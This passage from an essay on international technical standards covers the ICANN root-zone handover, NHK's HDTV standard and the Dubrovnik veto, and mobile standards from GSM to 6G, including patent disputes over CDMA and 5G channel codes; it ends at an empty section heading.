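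The incident showed that the US government's power came from its contracts, on which both Postel and Network Solutions depended. No law gave it authority over the operators, who had followed Postel because they trusted him. Randy Bush, a network engineer, thinks the test persuaded the government that it could not trust engineers with the root (Bush (2002), in *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked*). He may exaggerate, since the government had begun to intervene before the test, but that October the Commerce Department did forbid Network Solutions to change the root file without its written approval.

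### ICANN and the American contract

Postel told the Los Angeles Times in February 1998 that a plan could work only if essentially everyone agreed to it (*Net's Numbers Man Surveys the Domains*). The Commerce Department's final policy, the White Paper of June 1998, went some way towards such agreement. The department invited the private sector to form a non-profit corporation to manage names and addresses, and said it intended to end its own role by 30 September 2000. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) was founded in California in September 1998. Postel, who was expected to guide it, died two weeks later.

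Milton Mueller's *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025) covers the next two decades. Two summaries of the book differ on who decided in 1997 that a "global Internet community", rather than governments, should govern names. The publisher credits the United States, while the Internet Governance Project (2025), the research group Mueller writes for, credits the people who built the internet. Both are probably right, because the engineers had the idea and the US government controlled the contracts.

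ICANN made policy through committees of companies, engineers, user groups and governments, which supporters call multistakeholder governance. Governments could only advise, except for the US government, because ICANN managed the root under a Commerce Department contract. When a country wanted to change the entry for its domain ending, ICANN checked the request, the department approved it, and Network Solutions, which VeriSign bought in 2000, edited the root file.

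The department never used this power to cut off another country, but its influence went beyond routine approvals. In August 2005, after thousands of Americans complained, it asked ICANN to delay a planned .xxx domain for pornography. ICANN eventually rejected the proposal, then approved it in 2011. Other governments had also objected, so the American letter was not the only cause of the rejection, but no other government held ICANN's contract. In 2012 the department turned down ICANN's bid to renew the contract and made it apply again.

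### Governments ask for a share

The White Paper's deadline passed, and the department kept extending the arrangement. The deadline was a weaker promise than Intelsat's renegotiation clause because the United States had set it for itself and could change it.

Brazil, China, South Africa and other countries wanted an intergovernmental body to take over. They raised the issue at the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, which met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Delegates in Geneva could not agree and referred the matter to a working group. Before the group reported in July 2005, the United States announced that it would keep its role in approving changes to the root. In September the European Union surprised the Americans by proposing more international control.

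The Tunis summit still did not change who controlled the root. Governments created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting with no power to make decisions, and promised "enhanced cooperation" without defining it. They also agreed that no country should interfere in decisions about another's country-code domain.

The United States could refuse because the fallback, in Romer and Rosenthal's sense, was the existing system, which already suited it. Its opponents were a majority of states but had no working root that users would move to. American officials also argued, reasonably, that governments with a record of censorship would gain influence over ICANN.

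In December 2012 the ITU met in Dubai to revise its 1988 treaty on international telecommunications. Russia and several allies proposed giving states equal rights to manage internet names and numbers, then withdrew the idea. The final text contained vaguer clauses on spam and network security, and a non-binding resolution on the internet. Iran forced a vote on a different clause, about states' access to telecommunications services, and won by 77 to 33 with eight abstentions. The United States, Britain and many other countries then refused to sign the treaty. In all, 89 of the 144 eligible delegations signed.

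The one-country, one-vote rule therefore produced a majority against the United States, but the treaty had little effect on the internet. Signing it gave a state no authority over ICANN, and most of the companies that ran the network were still based in countries that refused to sign.

### Snowden and the end of the contract

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed that the agency was collecting internet traffic on a huge scale. The surveillance did not depend on the root, because controlling that file does not let anyone read messages. But American officials had argued for years that the world could trust their stewardship of the root, and the disclosures made that argument much harder to believe.

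In October the heads of ICANN, the IETF and the regional bodies that hand out addresses met in Montevideo and called for faster internationalisation of ICANN. These organisations' support had let the United States present its oversight as a technical formality. Brazil's president, whose communications the agency had monitored, announced a global conference on internet governance with ICANN's backing.

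On 14 March 2014 the Commerce Department said it would give up the contract if ICANN's participants could agree on a replacement. The plan needed broad support and had to keep the root secure and stable, serve those who relied on it, preserve the multistakeholder model and keep the internet open. The department said it would not accept a government or intergovernmental organisation in its own place. Negotiating the plan took two years. Participants gained the power to reject ICANN's budget and remove its directors, and ICANN set up a separate affiliate to carry out the technical work. Senator Ted Cruz and other Republicans said the United States was giving away the internet, and four American states sued to stop the handover. A federal judge refused to intervene, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016, 16 years after the White Paper's deadline.

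| Period | Who managed the root | Who could approve or refuse changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1983–1998 | Postel, and later Network Solutions as well | Informal, under US government contracts |
| 1998–2016 | ICANN, with VeriSign editing the file | The US Commerce Department |
| Since October 2016 | ICANN, with VeriSign editing the file | ICANN, which answers to its participants |

Tech Policy Press' *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us* points out that Mueller has taken part in these institutions as well as studied them. His title presents the change as a gain in independence, and the terms support that reading. The United States could hardly use its power to delete a country from the root, since doing so would have given others a strong reason to build their own root. By giving up that power voluntarily, it could rule out the successor it liked least. The loss of trust in 2013 probably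 explains the timing. A shift in technical power does not, because the American position in internet technology was still very strong when the terms changed, much as it had been when Intelsat's terms changed.

The United States kept some influence. ICANN is still a Californian corporation, subject to American courts and sanctions law. Radu counts ten of the 13 original root servers in the United States, with the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. The new arrangement faced a serious test on 28 February 2022, when Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domain endings, days after the invasion. ICANN refused on 2 March, saying its role was to keep the internet working, not to punish anyone.

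### New IP and the 20-year review

TCP/IP has outlasted American oversight of the root, but in September 2019 Huawei and other Chinese organisations challenged it by proposing a redesign called New IP at the ITU. They argued that future services, such as remote surgery and holographic calls, would need networks that guarantee delivery times. Critics in Europe and America feared that New IP would help operators, many of them state-owned, to identify users and cut them off. The IETF replied that engineers could improve the existing protocols without replacing them, and the ITU never adopted the proposal.

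China had taken its case to the body where governments and telephone companies have the most influence, as the supporters of virtual circuits had in the 1970s. Its obstacle was much larger than theirs, because billions of people now used TCP/IP. Although an open architecture makes networks easy to connect, a government can still filter traffic and license service providers without changing the protocols, as China already does. The Tony Blair Institute says restrictive models of the internet, led by China's, are spreading.

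In December 2025 the UN General Assembly completed its 20th-anniversary review of the two summits. Member states made the Internet Governance Forum permanent and reaffirmed that governments, companies, engineers and civil society should all take part in governing the internet. They gave no UN body authority over the root.

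## Japan's high-definition television standard

TCP/IP spread partly because it worked at a time when OSI products were scarce. In the early 1980s the Japanese public broadcaster NHK had a similar advantage in high-definition television (HDTV), which has about twice the horizontal and vertical resolution of ordinary television. NHK already had working cameras, recorders and displays, while most European and American work was still experimental. In 1986 Japan and the United States asked other countries to adopt NHK's system, but European governments blocked the decision and developed their own. By 1993 digital television was making both systems obsolete.

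### NHK's head start

NHK started its research in 1968. Takashi Fujio's team studied human eyesight, using projected 35-millimetre film as its benchmark, and concluded that a picture would need at least 1,000 lines. Japanese and American television had 525 lines, and European television had 625. NHK chose 1,125 because it is mathematically related to both older standards (15/7 of 525 and 9/5 of 625), so the number of lines favoured neither region. Corey Carbonara, an American academic who sat on a committee that backed NHK's system, describes the system's origins in the US National Association of Broadcasters' *HDTV World Conference Proceedings* (1991).

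In 1972 NHK drafted a programme of study for the CCIR, the ITU's committee on radio standards. Two years later the committee formally asked what standards it should recommend for high-definition broadcasts to the public. According to the ITU's records, the question listed affordable receivers and compatibility with existing television among the factors to consider. NHK had put HDTV on the agenda, but both factors later counted against its system.

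In *The development of HDTV in Europe*, Wood (2007) recalls that a delegation from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of broadcasters, visited NHK's laboratory in the late 1970s. The delegation admired the system but thought its use in Europe was "a long way off". NHK demonstrated the system in San Francisco in February 1981 and in Ireland in June 1982. Wood, who worked on the EBU's HDTV policy, went back to see the Irish demonstration many times. According to COIT, the Spanish telecommunications engineers' association, the system arrived many years earlier than expected.

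### Sixty fields a second

NHK's system showed 60 fields a second. Each field contained every other line of the picture, so two successive fields made a complete frame. Ordinary television in Japan and the United States also ran at 60 fields a second, but Europe's ran at 50. European broadcasters would therefore have had to convert every high-definition programme for viewers with ordinary sets.

A 60-field recording and a 50-field broadcast coincide at only ten moments each second. A converter has to construct the other 40 broadcast fields by estimating where each moving object would have been between two recorded fields. NHK built a machine that did this, and Wood calls it a magnificent achievement. But the converted pictures still had some faults, and each converter looked likely to cost about $1 million.

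Richard Green, the director of an American committee on advanced television, suggested that everyone use 80 fields a second, because it is easier to convert from a higher rate to a lower one. American engineers rejected the idea, which would have required them to use extra bandwidth for no obvious benefit. A technical compromise may have been possible, but it would have moved some of the cost from Europe to the United States and Japan.

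HDTV also needed about five times the bandwidth of ordinary television. In 1984 NHK, the Japanese government and Japanese manufacturers agreed on a compression method called MUSE, which reduced the signal to about 8 megahertz so it would fit in a satellite channel. Each field carried only part of the detail, and the receiver combined four fields to build the full picture. This worked well for still scenes, but a moving object appeared in a different place in each field, so the receiver had to compensate for the movement, and faults could appear. An ordinary television could not show a MUSE broadcast without a converter.

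### The Dubrovnik meeting

The CCIR was considering only a studio standard, which would let producers exchange programmes but leave each region free to choose how to broadcast them. The American government endorsed NHK's studio standard in 1985, after winning several changes to it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Won't Back Japan on High-Definition TV* (1989), the American film and video industry had a trade surplus of about $3 billion a year and stood to gain from a single format that worked everywhere, as 35-millimetre film did.

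Italian and Swiss broadcasters, among others, thought Europe should accept the Japanese format despite the conversion problem. French and German broadcasters and Britain's Independent Broadcasting Authority instead wanted a 50-field format for the 50-field countries, which they said made up 75 percent of the world. European manufacturers also worried about competing with Japanese technology.

Using television standards to protect an industry had a precedent in colour television. Crane's *TV technology and government policy* recounts how the United States failed to make its colour system the world standard at a CCIR meeting in 1965. France had developed its own system, partly to protect its manufacturers, and had won Soviet support for it, while West Germany had developed a third. The American government had also restricted exports of the video recorders that went with the American system,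 and lifted the restriction only just before the vote. Crane was arguing for government support of American HDTV, but the world did end up with three incompatible colour systems.

Before the CCIR met in Dubrovnik, Yugoslavia, in May 1986, NHK offered some European manufacturers free licences if they persuaded their governments to support its standard. The European Community organised support for a delay instead. *Dubrovnik impasse puts high-definition TV on hold* (Roizen, 1986) reports that a few European countries led by France raised technical, economic and even philosophical objections at the meeting, which others then accepted. Eastern bloc countries also supported a 50-field format. The delegates unanimously postponed the decision until the next assembly in 1990.

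Wood calls the meeting one of the most acrimonious in the ITU's history. He thinks American pressure backfired because it annoyed European broadcasters and made them more determined to refuse.

In the first section's example, a follower accepts the leader's standard because joining is worth 2 a year and running a separate system is worth 1. European governments also had to consider the cost of converters and lost sales of European equipment. If these were 0.5 and 0.7 a year, joining would be worth only 0.8, and Europe would do better to refuse. Postponing the decision also did little harm, because no European viewer had an HDTV service to lose.

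### Europe builds a rival

Several European governments and manufacturers left Dubrovnik thinking they had narrowly escaped. In October 1986 they began developing a complete 50-field system under Eureka, a European research programme. Crane puts the spending at over $200 million a year across 17 countries. An engineer's memoir, *The Highs And Lows Of Television*, gives a total of about $1 billion, which is consistent with five years at that rate.

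The studio format had 1,250 lines, twice the European 625. The broadcasting system, HD-MAC, let people move to high definition in stages. Some European countries already had advanced plans for D2-MAC, a satellite format of ordinary sharpness, and a D2-MAC receiver could also show HD-MAC broadcasts in ordinary quality. HD-MAC worked well enough to cover the whole of the 1992 Winter Olympics.

But most households had neither kind of receiver. Hart (1999), in *Digital Television in Europe and Japan*, describes the effect in Germany. The official satellites had to broadcast in MAC, and the first failed soon after its launch in 1987 because its solar panels did not unfold. Astra, a satellite run by a Luxembourg company, began broadcasting soon after its launch in December 1988. It could broadcast in PAL, the format German televisions already used, and its owners quickly leased all 16 channels.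 Germany's two main public broadcasters stopped using the official satellites in 1993 and became determined opponents of MAC.

### The American contest turns digital

In 1987 American television stations feared that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, would give spare television channels to mobile radio. They asked it to consider the needs of HDTV first. The FCC set up an advisory committee, which soon had almost 20 proposed systems to compare. In September 1988 the FCC decided that HDTV had to be compatible with the existing service and stay within the existing television bands. This ruled out NHK's original MUSE, which ordinary sets could not receive and needed 8.1 megahertz, while an American channel had only 6.

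The American government then withdrew its support for the studio standard as well. Members of Congress and electronics companies argued that endorsing it would give Japanese manufacturers a head start. In May 1989 American negotiators proposed that the CCIR adopt no standard until 1994, because agreement was not yet possible and a better system might appear by then. Four American studios were already using Japanese equipment, while the rival European system existed only as prototypes.

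Thirteen months later, in June 1990, the American electronics company General Instrument announced a better system, an all-digital design that fitted into a 6-megahertz channel. MUSE and HD-MAC processed pictures digitally but still sent them as analogue signals. A fully digital system sends the picture as a stream of numbers, which chips can compress much further. Broadcasters can also use the same capacity to carry several ordinary channels. By the end of 1990 two competing groups had switched to digital designs. NHK entered a reduced version of its system called narrow MUSE, but its engineers expected it to do badly because, unlike its rivals, it had to remain compatible with their original system.

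European governments abandoned HD-MAC in June 1993. That September, 120 broadcasters, manufacturers, satellite operators and public agencies formed the Digital Video Broadcasting (DVB) group. It asked broadcasters what they needed before choosing the technology, and the ITU soon adopted its satellite and cable specifications as recommendations. DVB could carry HDTV, but European companies first used it for ordinary and widescreen channels because none of them had found a way to make HDTV profitable.

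### MUSE in Japan alone

Japanese manufacturers started selling HDTV sets in 1990 for more than $30,000 each. The cheapest full-quality model cost about $9,800 in 1993, and manufacturers sold only 15,000 sets that year. In February 1994 Akimasa Egawa, the head of broadcasting at the Ministry of Posts and Telecommunications, said that MUSE was becoming obsolete and that Japan should move quickly to a digital system. He withdrew the proposal at once after protests from NHK, manufacturers and retailers, which had already invested heavily in satellites, picture tubes and chips for MUSE.

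By June 1997, according to industry figures in Hart's account, the Japanese had bought about 400,000 HDTV sets, compared with 8.3 million widescreen sets without high-definition circuitry. In March 1997, the ministry had announced that digital satellite broadcasting would begin before 2000. NHK had wanted to wait until about 2007, but it changed its top managers that summer, and the new ones were more willing to go digital.

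NHK's studio standard did better than MUSE. In the 1990s an ITU recommendation let studios use either the Japanese or the European system, although the United States formally objected that interim standards would delay a single worldwide one. The ITU later classed both as earlier systems and adopted a common digital picture, 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 lines high, at several picture rates. Junji Kumada of NHK prepared the draft that introduced the common picture. The draft kept an interlaced option, in which each field carries half the lines, because existing equipment already used it.

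### Why the lead did not become a rule

The veto at Dubrovnik probably owed more to industrial policy than to engineering. Italian and Swiss broadcasters faced the same conversion costs as the French and Germans but were willing to accept the Japanese format. European governments also coordinated their position for the next assembly through the EEC Council's *Council Decision of 7 December 1989* (1989). A leader that needs the consent of such states should offer their manufacturers a share of the business before those manufacturers invest in an alternative. NHK's best opportunity was probably around 1980, when the EBU still thought HDTV was far away. It offered free licences later, when European manufacturers already saw Japan as a threat.

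After the veto, Japan and the United States could still have adopted the system together, which might have given them what Gruber calls go-it-alone power. The American withdrawal ended that possibility.

The FCC would not accept the original MUSE for American broadcasting because the millions of televisions that Americans already owned could not receive it. The FCC had learned this lesson with colour. In 1950 it approved a colour system that existing sets could not receive, and in 1953, when Americans owned 24 million black-and-white sets, it replaced that system with a compatible one. HD-MAC had a milder version of the same problem, since it was compatible only with a new format that few households had. A leader should therefore make the first version of its technology work with the equipment people already have, even if this lowers quality. TCP/IP had this advantage because it could run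 over almost any existing network.

Digital television would have made MUSE obsolete even if the delegates at Dubrovnik had accepted the studio standard, because that standard did not cover broadcasting. A lead in one generation of technology may be worth little in the next, so followers who expect a new generation have good reason to delay. Each new generation of mobile networks has since given telephone makers a similar chance to catch up. An early leader is safer if it standardises the parts most likely to last, such as the shape of the picture, and leaves the compression method open to replacement. NHK had built its whole broadcasting service around MUSE, so Japan bore most of the cost of leaving the system.

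## Mobile telephone standards from GSM to 5G

While European governments were spending heavily on HD-MAC, they also backed GSM, a digital mobile telephone system that became the most widely used in the world. Mobile telephony has since moved to a new generation roughly every ten years, and the leading companies have changed. European manufacturers did best out of the second generation (2G), the American company Qualcomm owned key patents in the third (3G), and China's Huawei was among the leaders in the fifth (5G).

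### How companies write a mobile standard

A phone from one maker has to work with another maker's base station, the fixed radio equipment that connects it to the network, so both follow a shared standard that is thousands of pages long. A partnership called 3GPP has written most mobile standards since the end of 1998. Its partners are standards bodies from Europe, the United States, Japan, South Korea, China and, more recently, India. Companies take part by joining one of these bodies.

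Qualcomm (2017) describes 3GPP as 16 specialised working groups under three governing groups, with limited supervision of how the pieces fit together. Companies send a working group technical documents called contributions. According to PYMNTS (2024), companies submitted almost a million of these between the start of work on 5G and October 2023. The working group discusses and revises the contributions, studies whether the leading ideas are feasible, and decides by consensus under a chair elected from the member companies. If the members cannot reach consensus, they can vote, and a proposal needs 71 percent of the votes cast to pass. 3GPP publishes the results in numbered releases.

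PYMNTS adds that participants choose technologies on technical merit. That is the rule, but companies also have a financial reason to prefer their own inventions. A standard-essential patent covers something every product following the standard must do, so nobody can make such a product without infringing it. If the standard requires phones to correct errors with a particular code, the owner of a patent on that code can ask for a payment on every phone, including those made by rivals who argued against using the code. A patent on a cheaper circuit for the same code is not essential, because manufacturers can implement the code with a different circuit.

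Standards bodies therefore ask patent owners to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, usually without saying what price is fair. Hjelm explains in *Standards and Intellectual Property Rights in the Age of Global Communication* that, under the ITU's policy, a standard could not be adopted if the owner of an essential patent refused to license it on such terms, which gave any single owner a veto.

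### GSM

In the early 1980s Europe had several incompatible mobile systems, and a phone usually stopped working at the border. In 1982 the conference of European postal and telephone administrations set up a committee, the Groupe Spécial Mobile, to design a common system. Most of the administrations were state monopolies that would buy the equipment themselves.

Two commitments in 1987 gave GSM a market before it went on sale. In June the European Community ordered its members to reserve part of the 900 megahertz band for the new system by 1991. In September operators from 13 countries signed a memorandum in Copenhagen promising to open networks in 1991. Operators could now order GSM equipment without fear of being the only buyer, and manufacturers could invest knowing who their customers would be.

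HD-MAC had government money too, but Astra had never promised to use it. GSM also had few existing customers to carry over. Mobile phones were uncommon outside the Nordic countries when operators were planning the standard (Bekkers and West, 2006, *The effect of strategic patenting on cumulative innovation in UMTS standardization*).

The first commercial GSM network opened in Finland in 1991, and an Australian operator joined the GSM memorandum of understanding in 1992. By the late 2000s more than 80 percent of the world's mobile subscribers were on GSM or its 3G successor. Europe's technical head start was short, since American operators had digital networks within about two years. Its larger advantage was that many countries had committed to one system. An operator in Asia or Africa that chose GSM could buy from several competing manufacturers, and its customers could use their phones abroad.

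### Motorola's patents

In 1988 the operators asked suppliers to license their patents for free so that patents would not obstruct GSM. Motorola, the largest American participant, refused. *Intellectual Property Rights, Strategic Technology Agreements and Market Structure* (Bekkers, Duysters and Verspagen, 2000) found that the finished standard contained many essential patents, although its designers had taken great care to avoid a single owner who could block it.

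Motorola owned more of these patents than anyone else. It mostly declined to sell licences and instead signed cross-licences, which let each company use the other's patents. Its partners included Ericsson, Nokia, Siemens and Alcatel, and together the five companies sold most of the world's GSM equipment in the mid-1990s. Manufacturers with no patents to exchange had a much harder time getting licences.

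Bekkers and West give an estimate of zero to 13 percent for total GSM royalties. The low figure presumably applied to companies inside the exchange. On a $200 phone, an outsider paying the full 13 percent would owe $26 and a member perhaps nothing, a large gap in a business with thin margins.

European governments and operators chose GSM with little influence from Motorola, but the company had a large say in who could make the equipment. Europe's own manufacturers benefited from this as much as Motorola did, because the cross-licences kept out competitors from elsewhere.

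### The American choice

In the late 1980s the FCC let each American operator choose its own digital technology. By the mid-1990s the United States had three main systems. One was GSM, adapted to American frequencies. Another was an American design that also gives each call its own time slot on a shared frequency. The third was Qualcomm's IS-95, which uses code-division multiple access (CDMA).

CDMA lets all the phones in an area transmit at once on the same frequency and tells them apart by their codes. Suppose phone 1 multiplies each bit by the code (+1, +1) and phone 2 by (+1, −1). If phone 1 sends +1 and phone 2 sends −1, the signals are (+1, +1) and (−1, +1), which add up in the air to (0, +2). A receiver that multiplies this by phone 1's code and adds the results gets +2, which it reads as +1. Using phone 2's code, it gets −2, which it reads as −1. Real systems use much longer codes,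 so they can separate many calls.

The United States had competing mobile standards, and a phone made for one system did not work on another's network. Ericsson's *A new fight*, a chapter of the company's own history, blames these standards for the country falling behind Europe. It exaggerates in saying that Americans often could not phone one another, because the networks did connect calls between them. The policy of allowing competing standards did little for American phone makers, and Nokia became the largest supplier of phones in the United States in 1998.

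The American policy did have a benefit, although Americans put up with worse coverage for a decade. No operator could have used IS-95, Qualcomm's CDMA system, in the frequencies that Europe had reserved for GSM. Without customers in the United States and South Korea, Qualcomm might never have shown that CDMA worked on a large scale. The main 3G systems, including Europe's, all used CDMA.

### The fight over 3G

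On 29 January 1998 the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) chose W-CDMA, a system backed by Ericsson and Nokia, as the main radio technology for European 3G. It worked with GSM networks, so their operators could upgrade step by step. In March an American committee adopted the outline of cdma2000, a system backed by Qualcomm that let IS-95 operators do the same.

The two designs differed in how base stations kept time, how they arranged the signals sent to phones, and the chip rate, or number of code pulses sent each second. IS-95 sent 1.2288 million and cdma2000 sent three times as many, 3.6864 million, so that old and new equipment could share timing circuits and frequencies. Ericsson offered to lower W-CDMA's rate from 4.096 million to 3.84 million, but IS-95's supporters replied that this was still incompatible, according to RCR Wireless News' *U.S. DELEGATION PUSHES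 FOR 3G CONVERGENCE*.

In April 1998 Qualcomm told ETSI that it would not license the patents it claimed W-CDMA needed unless the system became compatible with IS-95. It took the same position at the ITU in October. Qualcomm (1998) announced that it would license its patents on reasonable terms for cdma2000 but not for the rival proposals. Under the ITU's policy this amounted to a veto. Ericsson responded that it would not license its soft handoff patents for cdma2000. Soft handoff keeps a moving phone in contact with two base stations at once. In December the ITU warned that it would consider only time-slot systems if the companies had not settled by the end of the year.

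Qualcomm's royalties were still small. Hjelm puts them at 4.1 percent of its 1998 sales, or a little over $120 million, though they were an important part of its profit. A harmonised standard would have brought in much more and opened Europe to Qualcomm's products.

Qualcomm also turned to Washington. One of its executives told a House subcommittee in June 1998 that the European choice would force American operators to build entirely new networks, and in September the Senate called for a single standard compatible with every older system. On 14 December the European Union adopted its decision on 3G. Five days later the Secretary of State, the Secretary of Commerce, the US Trade Representative and the chairman of the FCC sent a joint letter to Martin Bangemann, the European commissioner for telecommunications. They accused Europe of shutting out American technology before the ITU had finished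 its work. The Trade Representative, Charlene Barshefsky, called it "a question of basic fairness" because the American market was open to Europe's system.

Bangemann answered that the EU required only one operator in each country to use the European standard, so that phones would work across the Union, and left the others free to choose. This was formally correct, but the freedom made little difference in practice because Europe's large operators already ran GSM networks and wanted the system that let them keep using those networks.

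### The 1999 settlement

Ericsson and Qualcomm settled their lawsuits on 25 March 1999. Under the terms listed in Qualcomm (1999), both companies would support one CDMA standard with three optional modes, which were essentially W-CDMA, cdma2000 and a mode that sends and receives on the same frequency. Every mode had to work with both the GSM and the American type of core network. The companies licensed their patents to each other, with royalties on phones, and Ericsson bought Qualcomm's network equipment business. The ITU approved the detailed specifications on 5 November.

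In terms of the first section's game, Ericsson and Qualcomm kept separate systems and gave them a common name. The settlement ended their threats to block each other's products, and Qualcomm dropped its demand for compatibility in exchange for royalties on W-CDMA phones. The royalties were probably worth more to Qualcomm than compatibility would have been. Its own line of systems ended in 2008, when it dropped its planned successor to cdma2000 and backed LTE, the 4G standard that grew out of the European line, but it continued to collect royalties on W-CDMA and LTE phones.

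Torbjörn Ihre, Ericsson's director of EU affairs, told reporters that the industry had solved the problem without government interference, according to European Sources Online. He had an interest in saying so, but the evidence mostly supports him. Each company held patents that could block the other's system, and ten European and Asian operators were pressing for a common standard. The American letter may have added some urgency, but it did not open the European market, where the large operators all built W-CDMA networks.

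### More patents, more owners

Patents became a much larger part of the business after GSM. Bekkers and West compared GSM with its successor, UMTS, six years after each had its first stable version.

| | GSM | European 3G |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with patents declared essential | 23 | 73 |
| Patents declared essential | 140 | 1,227 |
| Estimated total royalty | 0–13% | 20% |

Four companies claimed 72 percent of the 3G patents: Nokia (248), Ericsson (244), Qualcomm (228) and InterDigital (168). InterDigital earned its income mainly from licensing. If each of the 73 owners needed a licence from every other, there would have to be 5,256 licences. A patent pool, which offers many owners' patents under one licence, could have reduced the number, but only seven owners, and only one of the ten largest, had joined the 3G pool. A company with many patents can negotiate good cross-licences on its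 own and has little reason to share a fixed fee with smaller owners.

### China's own 3G standard

China also sent a 3G proposal to the ITU in June 1998. The ITU (1998) received fifteen in all, six of them variations on W-CDMA. A Chinese state research academy developed TD-SCDMA with help from Siemens, and the ITU approved it as a 3G option. Most 3G networks sent and received on separate frequencies, whereas TD-SCDMA used a single frequency and switched between sending and receiving many times a second. Operators could therefore give more time to downloads when customers needed it, and did not need paired frequency bands.

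The Chinese government did not issue 3G licences until January 2009, years after Europe and Japan. It assigned the domestic standard, TD-SCDMA, to China Mobile, the largest operator, and the two foreign standards to the other operators. China Mobile had about 190 million TD-SCDMA customers by the end of 2013, but hardly any operator abroad adopted the system.

TD-SCDMA failed as an export, and waiting for it deprived Chinese users of several years of faster service. The benefits are harder to measure. Chinese manufacturers got a protected market and practice in international standards work, and the government had an alternative to point to when companies negotiated royalties with foreign patent owners. China Mobile pushed for a version of time-switching in 4G, which operators in India, Japan and the United States used, and most 5G networks now work the same way. China cannot take all the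 credit, because ETSI had also chosen a time-switching mode in 1998 for unpaired frequencies. The strongest evidence that China gained is that its companies entered the 5G negotiations with a large home market already committed to building whatever standard resulted.

### Who won the 5G codes

Radio signals pick up errors on the way, so transmitters use channel coding, which adds extra bits that let the receiver detect and correct those errors. The 3G and 4G standards used turbo codes for data. Qualcomm (2023) says that these would have needed too much power at 5G speeds, and that it began work on an alternative, low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, more than ten years before 5G. LDPC codes, which date from the 1960s, add check bits so that certain small groups of bits each contain an even number of ones. The receiver keeps testing the groups and correcting bits until every group passes.

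Huawei favoured polar codes, which the Turkish professor Erdal Arıkan published in 2008. Suppose a link loses half the bits sent over it. The transmitter takes two bits, a and b, and sends two others: one that is 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they match, and b itself. The receiver needs both transmissions to work out a, so it succeeds a quarter of the time. If it already knows a, either transmission gives it b, so it succeeds three-quarters of the time. The two sides can therefore fix the value of a in advance and put data only in b. Applying the same step to four bits gives success rates of 1/16, 7/16, 9/16 and 15/16. With enough repetitions, nearly every bit position is either almost certain to get through or almost useless, and the share of good positions approaches one half, the most any code can achieve on such a link. In 5G the blocks have between 32 and 1,024 positions, and the standard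 ranks them by reliability.

Polar codes were new, and in October 2016 a group including Ericsson, Orange, LG, NEC and Sony warned of "significant risk" in implementing them. Their 3GPP proposal, *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), noted that no commercial polar decoders existed and questioned how much chip area and energy they would need. It also raised concerns about flexible LDPC codes, so the dispute was not simply Huawei against everyone else.

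That autumn the working group chose LDPC codes for data and polar codes for the control channel, which carries the short messages that tell a phone when and how to send and receive. 3GPP's *RAN77 webinar summary* (2017) lists both among the essential functions of the first 5G release. Huawei presents the choice as recognition that polar codes were a theoretical breakthrough. LDPC codes got the larger role, since most traffic is data. But every 5G phone has to decode control messages, so a patent on the polar design can be just as essential as one on the data code.

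The companies did not always side with others from their own country. In 2018 Chinese internet users accused the computer maker Lenovo of having backed Qualcomm's code over Huawei's, and Huawei publicly thanked Lenovo for its support in the final round. The dispute showed how much people in China had come to see a committee's technical choice as a national contest.

### What 6G keeps

In June 2025 3GPP made LDPC and polar codes the baseline for its 6G studies. At a meeting in Bengaluru that August, an Apple engineer asked the companies which code they wanted for control messages sent to phones. All 23 that answered named polar codes, according to 3GPP's *FL summary #2 for AI 11.4.1 on Control Channel Coding* (2025). They included Qualcomm and three companies that had signed the 2016 warning, Ericsson, LG and NEC. Ericsson now saw no need for a change and asked that any extension let manufacturers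 reuse 5G hardware.

Earlier generations usually replaced the radio design, which gave latecomers an opening, but 6G offers a smaller one. Montojo (2026), Qualcomm's vice president for technical standards, writes in *Building the 6G standard* that 3GPP has already made 5G technologies the foundation of the 6G radio link. Qualcomm gains from that continuity, but the Bengaluru answers show that its competitors want it too.

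Royalties may end while the design is still in use. A patent expires 20 years after its filing date, so one filed in 2016 ends in 2036, about six years after the first 6G services. To keep earning royalties, a company also needs patents on later additions to the design, which gives it a reason to propose them.

3GPP settled the timetable for the first 6G release in Singapore in June 2026 (Chen, 2026, *3GPP sets 6G Release 21 timeline*). Engineers are due to fix its functions in December 2028 and its detailed interfaces in March 2029, and commercial services are expected around 2030 (Mercer, 2026, *6G standards take shape while 5G investment continues*, drawing on the European Commission).

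Other parts of 6G are still undecided. Tomás (2026), in *AI architecture remains unsettled as 6G core timeline compresses*, reports three options for AI in the core network: building it into existing functions, giving it a separate domain, or organising the network around AI agents. In *6G standards face fragmentation risk amid spectrum and AI disputes, Téral says*, Tomás (2026) reports that the analyst Téral expects 6G to be an evolution of 5G but sees a risk that disputes over spectrum and architecture will split the standard.

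### Counting influence

Politicians and journalists often measure leadership in 5G by counting patents. By early 2020 Huawei had declared about 3,000 families of 5G patents, more than any other company, followed by Samsung, ZTE, LG and Nokia. A family is the set of versions of one invention filed in different countries. Huawei had also submitted the most contributions to the 5G standards.

The patent figures are seriously flawed because companies declare their own patents essential and nobody checks the claims at the time. Bekkers and West found that 6,313 declarations for European 3G covered only 1,227 different inventions. They also cite an expert review that judged about 21 percent of a sample of 3G patents to be essential, a rate that would reduce the 1,227 to roughly 260. Owners can also understate their holdings. Six companies said they had essential patents without listing any, and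 one reportedly had a portfolio comparable to those of the four largest owners.

Errors of this size can reverse a ranking. If one company declares 300 patents and 20 percent are essential, it has 60 essential patents. A more careful company that declares 150, half of them essential, has 75. These counts don't measure the patents' value, because one patent on the main code matters more than several on a rarely used option.

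The number of contributions is no better as a measure. Eight organisations put their names to the 2016 warning about polar codes, but 3GPP adopted the codes anyway. Before the 2025 Bengaluru meeting, 17 companies or pairs of companies sent in proposals on the subject, and nearly all suggested keeping the 5G codes. A simple count would give companies credit even for proposals that suggested no change.

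A better method is to apply the first section's test of influence to one contested decision at a time. By that test Huawei had influence in 2016, because without it the committee would quite possibly have used no polar codes. But Huawei won only the smaller part of the decision. This method takes much longer than counting and covers only a few decisions, which is probably why the counts remain popular.

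### American restrictions and their reversal

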